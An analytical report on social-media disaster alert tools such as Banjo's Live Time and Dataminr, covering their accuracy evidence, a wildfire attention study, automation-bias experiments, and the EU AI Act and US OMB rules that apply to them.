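Guidelines 3, 4 and 6 would probably have exposed the problem in time. Guideline 6 would have required Banjo to name its algorithms and describe the data it had used to train and test them. A companion list of questions includes "What data does the vendor have about false positives and false negatives?" Another question is how the system prevents people from deliberately feeding it bad data, which would cover invented pleas like those after the Noto earthquake.

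The guidelines do not set a minimum standard. A company could answer the question about false positives with flattering figures from an evenly split test set. The auditors wrote only that following the guidelines "might have helped".

Utah could have run a simple test of Live Time because its 911 centres record when each call arrives. The state could have used the system for a month and counted how many alerts came before the first call about an incident, and how many matched no incident. The timing matters because Live Time received the 911 data. If it had only mapped 1,000 reported crashes a second after each call, it would have appeared to detect all 1,000 without giving anyone an earlier warning.

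### What is known about Dataminr's accuracy

Dataminr sells an alert service called First Alert to public agencies. In August 2026, the company won a $318 million contract from the US Defense Department (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon awards $318M contract for Dataminr alerting services technology*).

A Dataminr product sheet (2024) includes an example alert from 31 March 2023. It reported "extensive structural damage" from a large tornado in Little Rock, Arkansas, and gave the source as "Local Source via Social Media". The alert included what happened, where, and what kind of source reported it, but not how likely the report was to be true. Dataminr chose the example, so it can't be used to estimate how many other alerts were wrong.

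There appear to be no public independent figures for First Alert's precision or recall, no public government test report, and no public count of its false alarms. The product may still be accurate, and customers may have tested it privately. But Utah's purchase of Live Time shows that a large contract is not evidence of accuracy.

Dataminr's *Autonomous Real-Time Intelligence* advertises "superior accuracy" and more than 60 specialised language models, but gives no error rate. It also describes software agents that search public information for corroborating data. These could save staff a lot of work, but Dataminr doesn't explain how they distinguish an independent witness from someone who copied the first post. Dataminr's *New Lifelines*, a brochure for first responders, cites Hurricane Harvey, also without accuracy figures.

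The closest thing to a performance figure comes from *Total Economic Impact*, a study that Dataminr commissioned from the consulting firm Forrester. Dataminr says the study found a "90% reduction in irrelevant alerts" and a 414% return on investment. It also says that Forrester interviewed leaders from five organisations and used their answers to model an imaginary one with a 15-person operations centre. The results therefore reflect what some customers believed they had gained, and nobody compared a set of alerts with real events.

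An agency can't work out precision or recall from a 90% reduction either. Suppose it used to receive 1,000 irrelevant alerts and 50 useful ones, a precision of about 5%, and a filter removes 900 of the irrelevant ones. The seller could advertise a 90% reduction regardless of how many useful alerts the filter also removes. If the filter keeps all 50, precision rises to 33%. If it removes 25 of them, precision still rises to 20%, but the agency misses half of the events it used to hear about.

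Dataminr's customers and sales staff often compare the speed of its alerts with that of the news. The company quotes a military watch centre as saying it learned of a plane crash over the Potomac River 20 to 30 minutes before local news reported it. That lead is valuable to an office that would otherwise have waited for the news, but a local fire service needs to compare the alert with its first emergency call, which may have come before the alert.

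It is also unclear how much of the work is automated. The Intercept's *Twitter Surveillance Startup Targets Communities of Color for Police* (2020) cites two people familiar with Dataminr who said that staff did most of its monitoring by reading through posts. Dataminr replied that AI alone generated 97% of its alerts, but did not say whether this was true of those sent to police. Neither account gives an error rate. The division of work could matter in a disaster, when human analysts may not keep up with the volume of posts.

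The Intercept's sources also said that staff searched for crime mainly in poor areas with large minority populations. Dataminr denied that race or ethnicity played any part in its alerts. The claims come from anonymous sources and concern police work several years ago. But if a service searches some places more than others, a lack of alerts from a district may only mean that nobody looked there.

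At least one city asked Dataminr for evidence. When police in Syracuse, New York, wanted to use First Alert, a city review group prepared questions about bias and audits of the company's machine-learning tools, according to notes from the City of Syracuse (2022). Two weeks later, the group questioned Dataminr's staff. According to the minutes, *ST Meeting #27* (City of Syracuse, 2022), one member asked whether anyone had audited the algorithms. A company representative replied that social media providers have to approve public-sector clients, which did not answer the question. Another member then asked for information about completed audits, and the minutes record no answer.

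Dataminr's *The Buyer's Guide to Autonomous Real-Time Intelligence Platforms* also offers agencies 11 questions to ask vendors. Some may be useful, but a seller is unlikely to suggest a test that its own product would fail. Utah made the mistake of relying on a seller when it asked Banjo to help justify a purchase without competition.

### Alert services with published figures

Other organisations have published results for comparable tools. *Reuters Tracer* (2017) describes software that the news agency Reuters built to find news on Twitter. In a test against 2,536 headlines from Reuters, AP and CNN, the software found about 70% of the stories using 2% of Twitter's posts. Its developers estimated that this would rise to 95% with 10% of the posts, which Reuters would have had to pay for. Emergency agencies should therefore ask how much of each platform's data a supplier receives. The test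 is probably a poor measure of how well the software detects small disasters, because failing to detect a village flood that made no headlines would not have counted as a miss.

*Epitweetr* describes a way to test an alert tool without a complete list of real events. The software looks for early signs of public health threats on Twitter, and its developers compared it with people who monitored Twitter by hand. They calculated the share of each method's signals that matched a validated event and checked which method found events sooner. The comparison could not reveal threats that both methods missed, so it measures recall only in relative terms.

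Outsiders can also measure how well a service works if its users keep good records. ShotSpotter sells a system that detects gunfire with microphones. Public defenders in Brooklyn used a freedom of information request to get New York police records of what officers found after each alert, and examined about 62,000 alerts from nine years. Police had confirmed gunfire in only 16% of cases, according to The Record's *Police records show ShotSpotter is wildly inaccurate in New York City*. Some of the other alerts may have been correct, since a gunman can leave before the police arrive and nobody may find a bullet casing.

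## California wildfires: do responders rely on social media too much?

Utah's officials trusted Banjo's claims without testing them. People who follow social media during a disaster can also give it too much weight. An April 2026 study of California wildfires seemed to show that this costs money, but it has no information on whether any responder looked at a post. The University of Waterloo's *Social media pressures may boost costs of fighting wildfires* (2026) nevertheless warned of "costly over-reaction by emergency responders who monitor social media posts".

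### What the study measured

Garros Gong, then a doctoral student at Waterloo, led the study, which appeared in the journal *Production and Operations Management*. His team took the personnel, burned area and cost of each fire from US government situation reports for 2007 to August 2021. These reports mostly cover large fires that need crews for a long time. For each fire the team collected Twitter posts that used its official name, such as "Thomas Fire", from the day before the first report to the day of the last, and left out reposts. They then calculated a "gravity score", named after the physical law in which attraction grows with mass and falls with distance:

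Score = posts about the fire × population of the nearest metropolitan area ÷ distance to that area

Fires with higher scores had more personnel, even after the team adjusted for drought and the fire's initial size. The coefficient on the logarithm of the score was 0.549. If the team used the plain logarithm, twice the score corresponds to about 46% more personnel (2^0.549 ≈ 1.46).

The team found no significant overall relationship between attention and cost per acre. They had expected more attention to go with lower costs, because better information might allow a better-aimed response. Attention went with higher costs only in combination with large deployments (interaction coefficient 0.353). For a fire with a typical number of personnel, a higher attention score made no detectable difference to cost. For a fire with personnel one interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the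 data) above the median, a score increase of one interquartile range went with a cost per acre about 42% higher.

Adding the combined term hardly improved the model's predictions, although the effect sounds large. It reduced the average error in cost per acre from 1,023.6 to 1,020.6, or 0.3%. Gong said in the University of Waterloo's *The wildfire paradox* that visibility can reduce efficiency "beyond a certain point", but the model did not estimate such a point. In the model, the relationship grows steadily stronger as personnel increase.

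The study did not measure response times either. The University of Waterloo says the team's earlier work found that posts speed up the response. That work is probably the first part of Gong's dissertation, *Data-Driven Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, which reviewed existing tools for other crises and concluded that their functions "can presumably be applied to wildfire management". The wildfire data could not have tested the effect on response times well, because a search for official fire names misses posts written before a fire has a name, such as a report of smoke behind a house, which might help a fire service react sooner.

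### Fires near homes draw both posts and crews

A fire that threatens thousands of homes on the edge of Los Angeles brings out many crews and prompts many posts, so the two would rise together even if commanders never heard about the posts. To show that attention itself brings extra crews, a study has to compare fires that endanger similar numbers of homes but attract different amounts of attention.

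Gong's team included population and distance in the score to separate public attention from the effects of geography, but the formula increases those effects because it multiplies by population instead of dividing by it. Suppose two fires each attract 1,000 posts. One is 20 kilometres from a metropolitan area of 10 million people, and the other is 200 kilometres from one of 500,000. The first fire's score is 200 times as high. The team found that the score explained costs better than the number of posts did, as one would expect if closeness to a city were driving the costs.

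The team anticipated this objection, noting that they measured spending on firefighting, not property damage, and adjusted for fire size. That does not solve the problem, because the engines, aircraft and crews needed to defend homes are themselves firefighting costs. The adjustments they describe, such as those for drought, fire size and season, do not include the number of homes in danger.

Cost per acre is also a poor measure of waste, because it rises when firefighters keep a fire small. If a fire service spends $2 million and stops a fire at 100 acres, the cost is $20,000 an acre. If it spends the same amount on a fire that burns 10,000 acres, the cost is $200 an acre. The first operation looks less efficient but may have saved a town.

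Another weakness is that the team collected posts until a fire's last official report, so some of them came after the crews had arrived. People may have written some of these posts because a large deployment is news. The team also removed observations with extreme values, which probably excluded some of the largest and most discussed fires, where public pressure should be strongest.

Gong's team acknowledge that they found associations, not proof of a cause. They looked for an outside factor that changes attention without changing the fire, but found none strong enough. One candidate might be other news, since a fire that starts on election day may get less attention than an identical fire a week later. They still conclude by describing attention as a motive for sending unnecessary crews, which the data do not justify. Public pressure may well affect deployments, but this study does not establish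 by how much, or whether the extra crews were unnecessary.

The team's proposed "reverse audit" is still useful. Managers would look for fires that are physically dangerous but get little attention, and check whether these have enough crews. This takes little effort and would help even if attention turned out to have no effect. The team also proposes including the gravity score in formulas for allocating resources. That would be a mistake, because it would give more to places near cities where people post a lot, and less to rural areas with coverage gaps.

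Even a perfect version of this study would measure only the pressure of public attention, not reliance on social media. A commander may send more crews because a mayor calls or TV reporters arrive, without opening a social media tool. A dispatcher may trust a false pin on a dashboard during a fire that hardly anyone has noticed. Protecting commanders from publicity would not make dispatchers check pins, so the two problems need different remedies.

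### How a map can encourage automation bias

People with automation bias check a machine's output too little and tend to discount information that contradicts it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *In Automation We Trust* (2020) describes the 2009 crash of a Turkish Airlines flight, which killed nine people. An altitude instrument failed, and the pilots may have relied too much on the autopilot.

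Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong output, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system gave no alert. For example, a dispatcher might send a boat to a false map pin (commission) or never ask about a flooded street because the map shows nothing there (omission).

Several common features of dashboards could encourage these errors, including the way they hide uncertainty. Suppose a map shows 20 red pins, and the classifier has correctly estimated that each has a 30% chance of being a real rescue request. On average only six are real, but the dispatcher sees 20 identical pins. A single score for a district can hide even more, because it combines doubts about the classification, location and truth of the posts.

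A map can also turn one post into several pins. If someone writes that water is rising on three streets, the software may draw a pin for each, and copies of the post or ambiguous street names can add more. A dispatcher may mistake the resulting cluster for independent reports. Drawing lines between pins from the same original post would show that they share a source.

Empty areas are a less obvious problem. On most maps, a district where nothing has happened looks the same as one where nobody can post. Samuels found too few posts to analyse in parts of Houston, and a map that left those parts blank would look reassuring. If they were shaded grey for "too few posts to judge", staff would at least know to look for other information.

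*CrisiSense-RAG* (2026) describes software that estimates disaster damage from posts and images, and recommends that a person review any estimate below a set level of confidence. The software also keeps the posts and images behind each estimate so that analysts can check them. These checks matter because the developers found that posts contradicting the general pattern could mislead the software, and that it sometimes applied findings too broadly across a region.

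According to research cited by Kahn and colleagues, designs reduce automation bias best when they make people check the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A link to the original post next to each pin is therefore probably more useful than a figure such as "87% confident", because the dispatcher can read the post and disagree with the system.

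Better software does not remove the danger. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. CSIRO's fire alerts show how this could happen. They were all correct in the replay of January 2013 but often wrong the following winter, so an officer who stopped checking them in January would have been wrong more often than right by July.

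### What emergency staff say about trust

Surveys and interviews suggest that emergency staff are more often wary of social media than too trusting. In the 2022 survey by Purohit and colleagues, unverified information was the second most common barrier, after a lack of staff or management support. Most respondents still thought social media could be very valuable for judging the extent and impact of a disaster and for learning what other agencies were doing. Fewer than half rated it as highly for working out what victims need, so staff seem to have the least faith in posts for the task closest to rescue.

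Over 80% of respondents at local agencies reported using social media daily or weekly, compared with just over 70% at regional and national bodies, where about 10% never used it. These figures probably overstate general use, because the researchers recruited volunteers through professional mailing lists and LinkedIn. Fewer than half of the respondents (47%) worked in the United States, and 36% worked in Portugal.

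The 11 people the researchers interviewed said that checking posts took work but had benefits. A meteorologist said it was hard to separate useful posts from "people exaggerating things", but liked videos because they show how deep the water is. A county emergency manager had used pictures and videos to find many more flooded places than people had officially reported, so relying only on official reports would have been the greater mistake in that case.

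More direct evidence comes from users of SMART, a tool from Purdue University that filters Twitter posts and puts them on a map. Snyder, Karimzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Situational Awareness Enhanced through Social Media Analytics*, interviewed eight law enforcement officers and five members of the US Coast Guard, which had used SMART during four hurricanes in 2017. Almost all said they never acted on social media alone, because of agency policy or because they doubted its accuracy. They used posts as a reason to investigate. Several said the tool had sped up their decisions by as much as 15 to 20 minutes, and none could recall taking a wrong action based on it.

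This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that such errors are rare. Even if one in five users had made such a mistake, there would be about a 5% chance (0.8^13) that 13 randomly chosen users had made none. The interviewers also belonged to the group that had built SMART, and people may not like to admit errors to a tool's developers. Errors of omission are especially hard to report, because a user who overlooked someone in need may never find out.

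Some agencies checked posts by sending personnel to the scene. If a post was false, they would probably have counted the trip as a successful check rather than a wrong action, even though it took a patrol away from other work. After the Noto earthquake, crews made similar trips to empty addresses.

The four Australian intelligence specialists interviewed by Mason and Power had more formal ways of checking information. Police used the Admiralty code, which separately rates the reliability of a source and the information itself. An officer might read a person's earlier posts, search for older copies of a photograph and compare its location with Google Street View. One specialist said, "you spend 90% of your effort excluding the unreliable commentary".

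Some of that doubt may not reach decision-makers. The specialists said that decision-makers preferred visual information, and one used special software to build a storyboard. A commander who sees only the finished picture cannot tell which parts the analyst was unsure about unless it includes the ratings. The specialists also said that many staff use such software only during large emergencies. One praised a tool that a new user could learn in five minutes, but that leaves little time to explain how the tool fails.

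### Small offices and new AI tools

More recent studies cover AI in general, not just social media. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) draws on workshops and interviews that Aspen Digital held with 49 people from 37 organisations between December 2025 and March 2026. The emergency managers said that keeping track of an unfolding situation was one of their hardest tasks. One described "constantly having to filter through a lot of white noise". Several organisations used advanced AI tools, including social media dashboards, but most of those organisations were large, such as state agencies and populous counties.

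Many participants doubted the accuracy of current AI models. They also worried that staff without guidance or training, particularly less experienced ones, would miss errors in language models' output and base decisions on them. *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a case study based on separate workshops with American emergency managers, reports similar fears about accuracy and overreliance. These fears are predictions about colleagues, and neither source counts actual mistakes.

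Over-trust cannot yet be widespread if few emergency offices have the tools. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026) found 1,179 AI products that might be useful in emergency management, but concluded that most state and local emergency offices were still in the earliest stages of adopting AI. Cost is one reason. *Investigating the Role of AI in Emergency Management* (Foubert, Park and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 32 emergency managers, describes commercial products as extremely expensive and usually limited to narrow uses.

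Staff shortages can prevent an agency from using a dashboard, but they can also make an agency that has one more likely to trust it too much. More than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have at most one full-time employee, according to research cited by Greenberg and Anderson. In the survey by Purohit and colleagues, over 60% of the answers about job roles described people with several roles. Someone who is answering calls, briefing the mayor and watching a map has little time to verify a post pinned on it. A policy against acting on posts alone may therefore fail in a disaster even if it works on a quiet day, because staff don't have enough time to check the posts.

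### What the West Point experiment found

Experiments can measure over-trust better than interviews can, because researchers know which advice was wrong. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries, aged 25 or under, who had attended university and took the same test in 2022.

Each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft, for seven or ten seconds each, and decided whether the aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right, and told participants either that the adviser had been tested extensively or that it was still being tested.

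The team measured automation bias in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to find the right answer themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. These shares include rounds in which the AI was right. Using a statistical model, the team estimated that the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public when the AI was wrong.

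The cadets may have done better partly because they were more skilled at identifying aircraft. In practice rounds they identified 77% correctly, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance. People who cannot tell the aircraft apart have a good reason to take advice. The difference remained after the team adjusted for practice scores, so skill probably does not explain all of it. The cadets had also received training in AI and military decisions, but the experiment cannot show that this training caused the difference.

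The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would suggest that distrust is much more common than over-trust. This figure is doubtful. The AI gave advice in four of the nine randomly assigned conditions, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each should have received it about 524 times. The published total is 516, so the team seems to have counted nearly every such round, including those in which the cadet already agreed with the AI. A cadet who was right from the start and had nothing to change would then count as having rejected good advice.

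A more useful result for software buyers is that cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser had been extensively tested. In the experiment, the "tested" adviser was as likely to be wrong as the other one. The researchers still regard the cadets' trust as well judged, and in real life it often would be. Staff might likewise trust a dashboard more because its seller says it has been tested, and Banjo's case shows that such claims can be very unreliable.

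The experiment shows that people with relevant training can resist wrong advice from a machine when they have the evidence in front of them. This finding probably applies to a dispatcher who can open a post and see that it is about a swimming pool. It applies much less to a dispatcher looking at a pin on a map, because nobody can tell from the screen whether a family is at that address. The cadets also worked on one picture at a time, with no lives at stake, while a dispatcher may have hundreds of posts to read and calls to answer. The experiment tested only errors of commission, so it provides no evidence on whether staff overlook places where the map is empty.

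Brief training might even increase automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), the 9,000-person study that supplied the public sample, found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. If the same is true of emergency staff, a five-minute introduction could make sceptical users trust the software too much. Training should therefore include examples of the software being wrong.

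### The experiment nobody has published

Emergency staff may trust social media dashboards too much, but researchers have barely measured this. No published experiment appears to have given staff wrong classifications of posts and counted how many they accepted. Evidence from aviation and the military makes it likely that some staff would accept wrong classifications, but it doesn't show how often this would happen in an emergency operations centre.

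*Closing the Knowledge Gap in Designing Data Annotation Interfaces* (2024) concerns people who label disaster posts, not people who receive a classifier's output. One participant put a post in the transport category because it mentioned a car, although the post had nothing to do with the storm, and estimated that they chose categories by keyword about 70% of the time. So people who work quickly can make the same mistakes as a keyword filter, and a person who checks the software's labels by keyword will miss many of its errors.

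Researchers could run the missing experiment without much difficulty by giving dispatchers posts from a past flood on one of two dashboards, one with plain pins and the other with links to the posts and shading for areas without data. They would deliberately make some labels wrong. If dispatchers accepted 18% of the wrong labels on one dashboard and 8% on the other, about 175 decisions about wrong labels on each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Twenty dispatchers per dashboard could each judge ten wrong labels, though the researchers would need somewhat more decisions because one person's decisions tend to be alike. They should also remove some real requests from the map and record whether any dispatchers ask about the empty streets.

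## Laws and government rules that apply to these tools

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 will require makers of some emergency software to help users stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a tool's output too much. This requirement starts in December 2027 and applies only to tools that help decide where crews go. Nobody has measured how often emergency staff accept a dashboard's mistakes. In the United States, federal agencies had until April 2026 to meet testing rules, but these rules do not bind the states and counties that run most disaster responses.

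### When the AI Act treats a tool as high-risk

Most duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, many of which the Act lists in Annex III. Point 5(d) includes AI intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch first responders, or to set priorities for dispatching them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain how the Commission would apply this point. These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026).

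A public post is probably not an "emergency call". The Commission takes the term's meaning from EU telecoms law, where an emergency communication is a message from a person to an official answering point, and can be a text or a video. The Mill Street post was not addressed to anyone. If its author had sent the same words to a messaging number run by the emergency call centre, software that classified the message would probably be high-risk, regardless of what happened next. For public posts, whether the tool is high-risk depends on how closely it is tied to dispatch.

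An analyst's background map of where people are posting about floods would probably fall outside point 5(d). The European Commission's examples of systems outside the point include those that "process social media feeds to detect when a new topic is trending", as long as they are not intended to decide when or where to send crews. Earthquake and fire detectors like those of USGS and CSIRO would fit this description.

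A tool that ranks rescue requests would almost certainly be high-risk, because its purpose is to set priorities. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that human involvement does not affect the classification, so this holds even if a dispatcher makes the final choice. The Commission's closest example, which it considers high-risk, is software that picks out life-threatening calls in a queue and leaves the decision to the call-taker.

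The seller of a ranked list of pleas might claim the exemption for preparatory work. The Commission would exempt a tool that interprets weather data before a probable flood to help place crews, because analysts and the commander confirm the assessment. But ranking pleas from people already in danger is hard to describe as preparation. According to another law firm, Cuatrecasas, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation does not qualify. The exemption also does not cover profiling, which means automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, such as their health. Software that moved a plea up the list because its author needed dialysis might count as profiling.

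Automatic dispatch is high-risk under any interpretation of the rules. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems also include software that only gives staff a clear recommendation about where to send wildfire crews.

A map with an unranked pin for every post that a classifier labels a rescue request is a difficult case, between the background map and the ranked list. The Commission exempts software that shows a commander existing facts, such as where casualties are, without evaluating them. But a classifier evaluates posts, and a household whose post it rejects gets no pin. An agency that buys such a map to direct boats should assume it is high-risk.

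The classification depends on the purpose the provider intends, so a company can sell a tool for "situational awareness" and avoid the high-risk duties. If an agency then repurposes the tool to rank rescues, the Act treats the agency as the provider, with all of a provider's duties. Under amendments that the European Union adopted in July 2026, the original company must normally help by sharing documentation and known weaknesses, unless it has clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. An agency that overlooks such a clause in the contract could be responsible for testing software it cannot inspect.

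### What the Act requires, and from when

Four of the duties for high-risk systems bear directly on the failures of social media tools:

- **Risk management.** The provider must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance.
- **Data quality.** The data for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and suited to the place of use. A provider could hardly justify selling a flood classifier in Romania if it had tested it only on posts from Texas.
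- **Logging.** The system must record events automatically, and the agency must keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- **Human oversight.** Users must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it. The agency must give this task to people with the necessary training and authority.

The provider must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. This would give buyers the kind of figure missing from Dataminr's public material, though the Act sets no minimum precision or recall. A provider could meet this duty with an inflated score from an evenly split test set. Public agencies must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it.

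These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but less than a month before, the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that starts using a ranked list in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply.

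A weaker duty is already in force and also applies to background maps. Providers and users of any AI system must take measures to help their staff understand AI, though under the 2026 amendments they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

### "High-impact" AI in US federal agencies

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for federal agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects health or public safety, among other things. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is used for the safety-critical functions of emergency services, for social media monitoring by law enforcement, or for translation that directly informs an agency's decision, which could include translating a plea for help.

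The American test depends on how much weight the output carries in a decision, while the European test depends on the tool's intended purpose. A federal agency could argue that a ranked list is not a principal basis for its decisions because staff always check posts before acting, as users of the SMART tool said they did. That argument would be sound when there are few posts to check, but if one officer had hundreds to read in a night, the list might in practice decide who was sent a rescue boat. OMB's definition partly covers this situation, since AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision.

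Some detectors do not count as AI under the memorandum, because it excludes systems that follow only rules written by people. The USGS earthquake formula, which uses two hand-picked constants, would probably be excluded, but a classifier trained on labelled posts would count as AI.

Before deploying high-impact AI, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world results. If the seller won't reveal the model or its data, the agency must test it another way, such as by giving the software test cases and observing the output. The agency must also write an impact assessment that compares the tool with existing procedures, and someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review it. A named official must then sign to accept the risk. After that, the agency must monitor performance, train operators and provide suitable human oversight. An agency that doesn't meet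 these requirements must stop using the AI function.

Rules like these would have required Utah to test Live Time before using it. But the memorandum sets no minimum standard for passing the test, and the reviewer works for the same agency that wants to use the tool.

OMB also provides three ways around the requirements:

- An official can determine in writing that a use on the presumed list is not really high-impact.
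- A pilot of limited scale and duration is exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. People should be able to opt in or out where possible, which is hardly practical when software reads strangers' posts.
- The chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

A hurricane is an obvious reason for such a waiver. The officer must renew it every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must normally publish a summary with the reasons. The public should therefore be able to learn that an agency skipped a test, though perhaps only after the disaster.

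*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces these rules and an earlier memorandum under President Biden to the same decade of advocacy, so the idea of minimum practices has survived a change of administration.

### FEMA and the public inventory

Most federal agencies must publish a list of their AI uses every year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes FEMA, listed 238 uses for 2025, including 86 for law enforcement, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). FEMA had 10 entries in the list that DHS (2025) published a year earlier. It is unclear whether any of them was a social media tool.

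DHS's *Privacy Act of 1974* (2016), a public notice, proposed a system of records for FEMA's use of public social media posts for situational awareness. However, FEMA would not have to list this monitoring in the AI inventory if its staff searched by keyword and read the posts themselves. The inventory does include similar software. FedScoop reports an entry for a vendor that uses commercial language models to review and categorise incoming tips.

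The inventories can also leave out the largest purchase mentioned so far, the Defense Department's contract for Dataminr's alerts, because the department does not have to list its individual uses.

### Why counties are outside the federal rules

OMB's memorandum applies to agencies as federal law defines them, which means bodies in the federal executive branch. It doesn't cover state emergency offices, county dispatch centres or city fire departments. If FEMA and a county used the same product in the same flood, only FEMA would have to test it first. The county's duties would come from state law, local policy and its contract with the seller. Utah, for example, offers advisory guidelines for buying such software.

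This gap matters because local staff send the boats, while FEMA mostly supports them with money, supplies and specialist teams. Small offices are also the least able to test software without guidance.

### Privacy law and the evidence of errors

A public post is still personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and a plea for rescue may contain an address, children's ages and a medical condition. The GDPR permits the use of personal data to protect someone's life or carry out a public task, so it does not prevent a rescue, but it is more restrictive about everyone else's posts. The Harvey researchers bought 47 million posts to find 1,865 rescue requests. An agency that collected posts on that scale would have to justify holding data about many people who were never in danger, keep only what it needed, and delete it when it was no longer needed.

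American law is less strict. The Privacy Act of 1974 requires federal agencies to give public notice when they keep records they can look up by a person's name or other identifier, which is why DHS issued its 2016 notice. The Act generally does not apply to counties.

Deleting posts makes it hard to discover errors afterwards, especially missed requests. These are among the posts the software rejected, which an agency has the least reason to keep because they appear irrelevant. False alarms are easier to find because the agency has good reason to keep the posts the software selected. In the example from the first section, a classifier rejected 989,110 of a million posts, including 100 real requests. A random 1% sample of the rejected posts would contain one missed request on average, with a 37% chance (0.99^100) of containing none, so the agency could not use it to estimate recall. A 10%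 sample would contain about ten, enough for a rough estimate, but the agency would have to hold nearly 99,000 posts, mostly from people who had nothing to do with the emergency.

The AI Act's six months of logs would help an inquiry, but they might be gone if an inquiry into a January flood began in September. Logs of the software's decisions are also of limited use without the posts, because nobody can tell from a score whether the person who posted needed help. Utah's auditors ran into a similar problem with Live Time.

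The 2026 amendments let providers and users of AI process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias, but only where this is strictly necessary and other data will not do. They must not give other parties access to the data, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The access rule could keep out independent researchers, and the deletion rule would prevent anyone from testing the next version of a tool on the same people. Neither rule prevents researchers from looking for coverage gaps by neighbourhood, as the Harvey studies did, because census totals for an area are not data about an identifiable person.

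Platform terms also restrict data collection. X charges for access and has long required developers to delete their copies of posts that the author deletes or X takes down. The rule protects survivors who no longer want an address online, but it also erases evidence of hoaxes when a hoaxer deletes a false plea or X suspends the account. Platforms can also decide which agencies get data, as Dataminr's representative told Syracuse.

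### Who is responsible for a false alert

Suppose software ranks an invented plea for help first, a rescue crew goes to the address, and someone elsewhere drowns while the crew is away. The AI Act provides for fines but gives the victim's family no right to compensation, and each member state decides how far public bodies can be fined. The family might have a claim against the software's manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They would not have to prove negligence, but they would have to show that a defect in the software caused the death. That would be difficult if a human dispatcher had decided where to send the crew and the crew might have reached the victim too late anyway. The directive does not cover the agency's wasted fuel and staff time, so the agency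 could recover those costs only under its contract.

In the United States, the federal government has broad immunity for decisions that involve judgement or policy, and the federal disaster relief law includes the same protection. State rules vary, but many protect emergency services from liability. The official who signed to accept the risk under OMB's rules is accountable within the agency, but signing does not make the official liable to victims.

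The hoaxer is often the easiest person to blame. Japanese police arrested the man who made up a plea about a trapped family in Wajima, on suspicion of obstructing official work by deception. Such arrests may deter others, but this one came more than six months after the earthquake, and it would not settle whether an agency should have checked the plea.

The table compares the main rules. None of them would ensure that a household finds out that software missed its request for help, because usually nobody would know about the error.

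| Tool and user | Who must test | Who must be told | Who may be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: ranked list or automatic dispatch, from December 2027 | The provider, before sale | The buyer, about accuracy; the national authority, about serious incidents; people affected by decisions the tool helps to make | The manufacturer, for injury caused by a defect; the agency, under national law |
| EU: background map | Nobody, under the high-risk rules | People whose data the agency holds, with exceptions | The same as for a ranked list |
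| US federal agency: high-impact AI | The agency | OMB and the public, about waivers and decisions that a use is not high-impact | The government, subject to broad immunity; the seller, under contract or state law |
| US state or county | Depends on state law, local policy and the contract | Depends on state law and local policy | The agency, subject to state immunity; the seller, under contract or state law |

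## What an agency should test and limit before it acts on alerts

The European and American rules set no minimum accuracy for social media alerts, so each agency has to decide how much evidence it needs before it acts. The cases so far suggest that the answer depends on the action:

| Case | Source of the error | Action taken | Cost | Reversible? | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
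| Earthquake emails, Australia | People discussing earthquakes when none had just happened | Duty officers read the emails | Minutes | Yes | Seismographs |
| Fire emails, Australia | Other meanings of "fire" | Staff read the emails | Seconds or minutes | Yes | The posts themselves |
| Hurricane Dorian pictures | A classifier that mistook maps and rough seas for damage | Volunteers checked 29,136 pictures | Up to two days' work for 28 people | Yes | The volunteers |
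| Hurricane Harvey | People in danger who did not post | None | Unknown, possibly lives | No | Census and damage data, long afterwards |
| Noto earthquake | Invented pleas, passed on by telephone | Crews went to the addresses | Crews' time | No | Crews found nobody |
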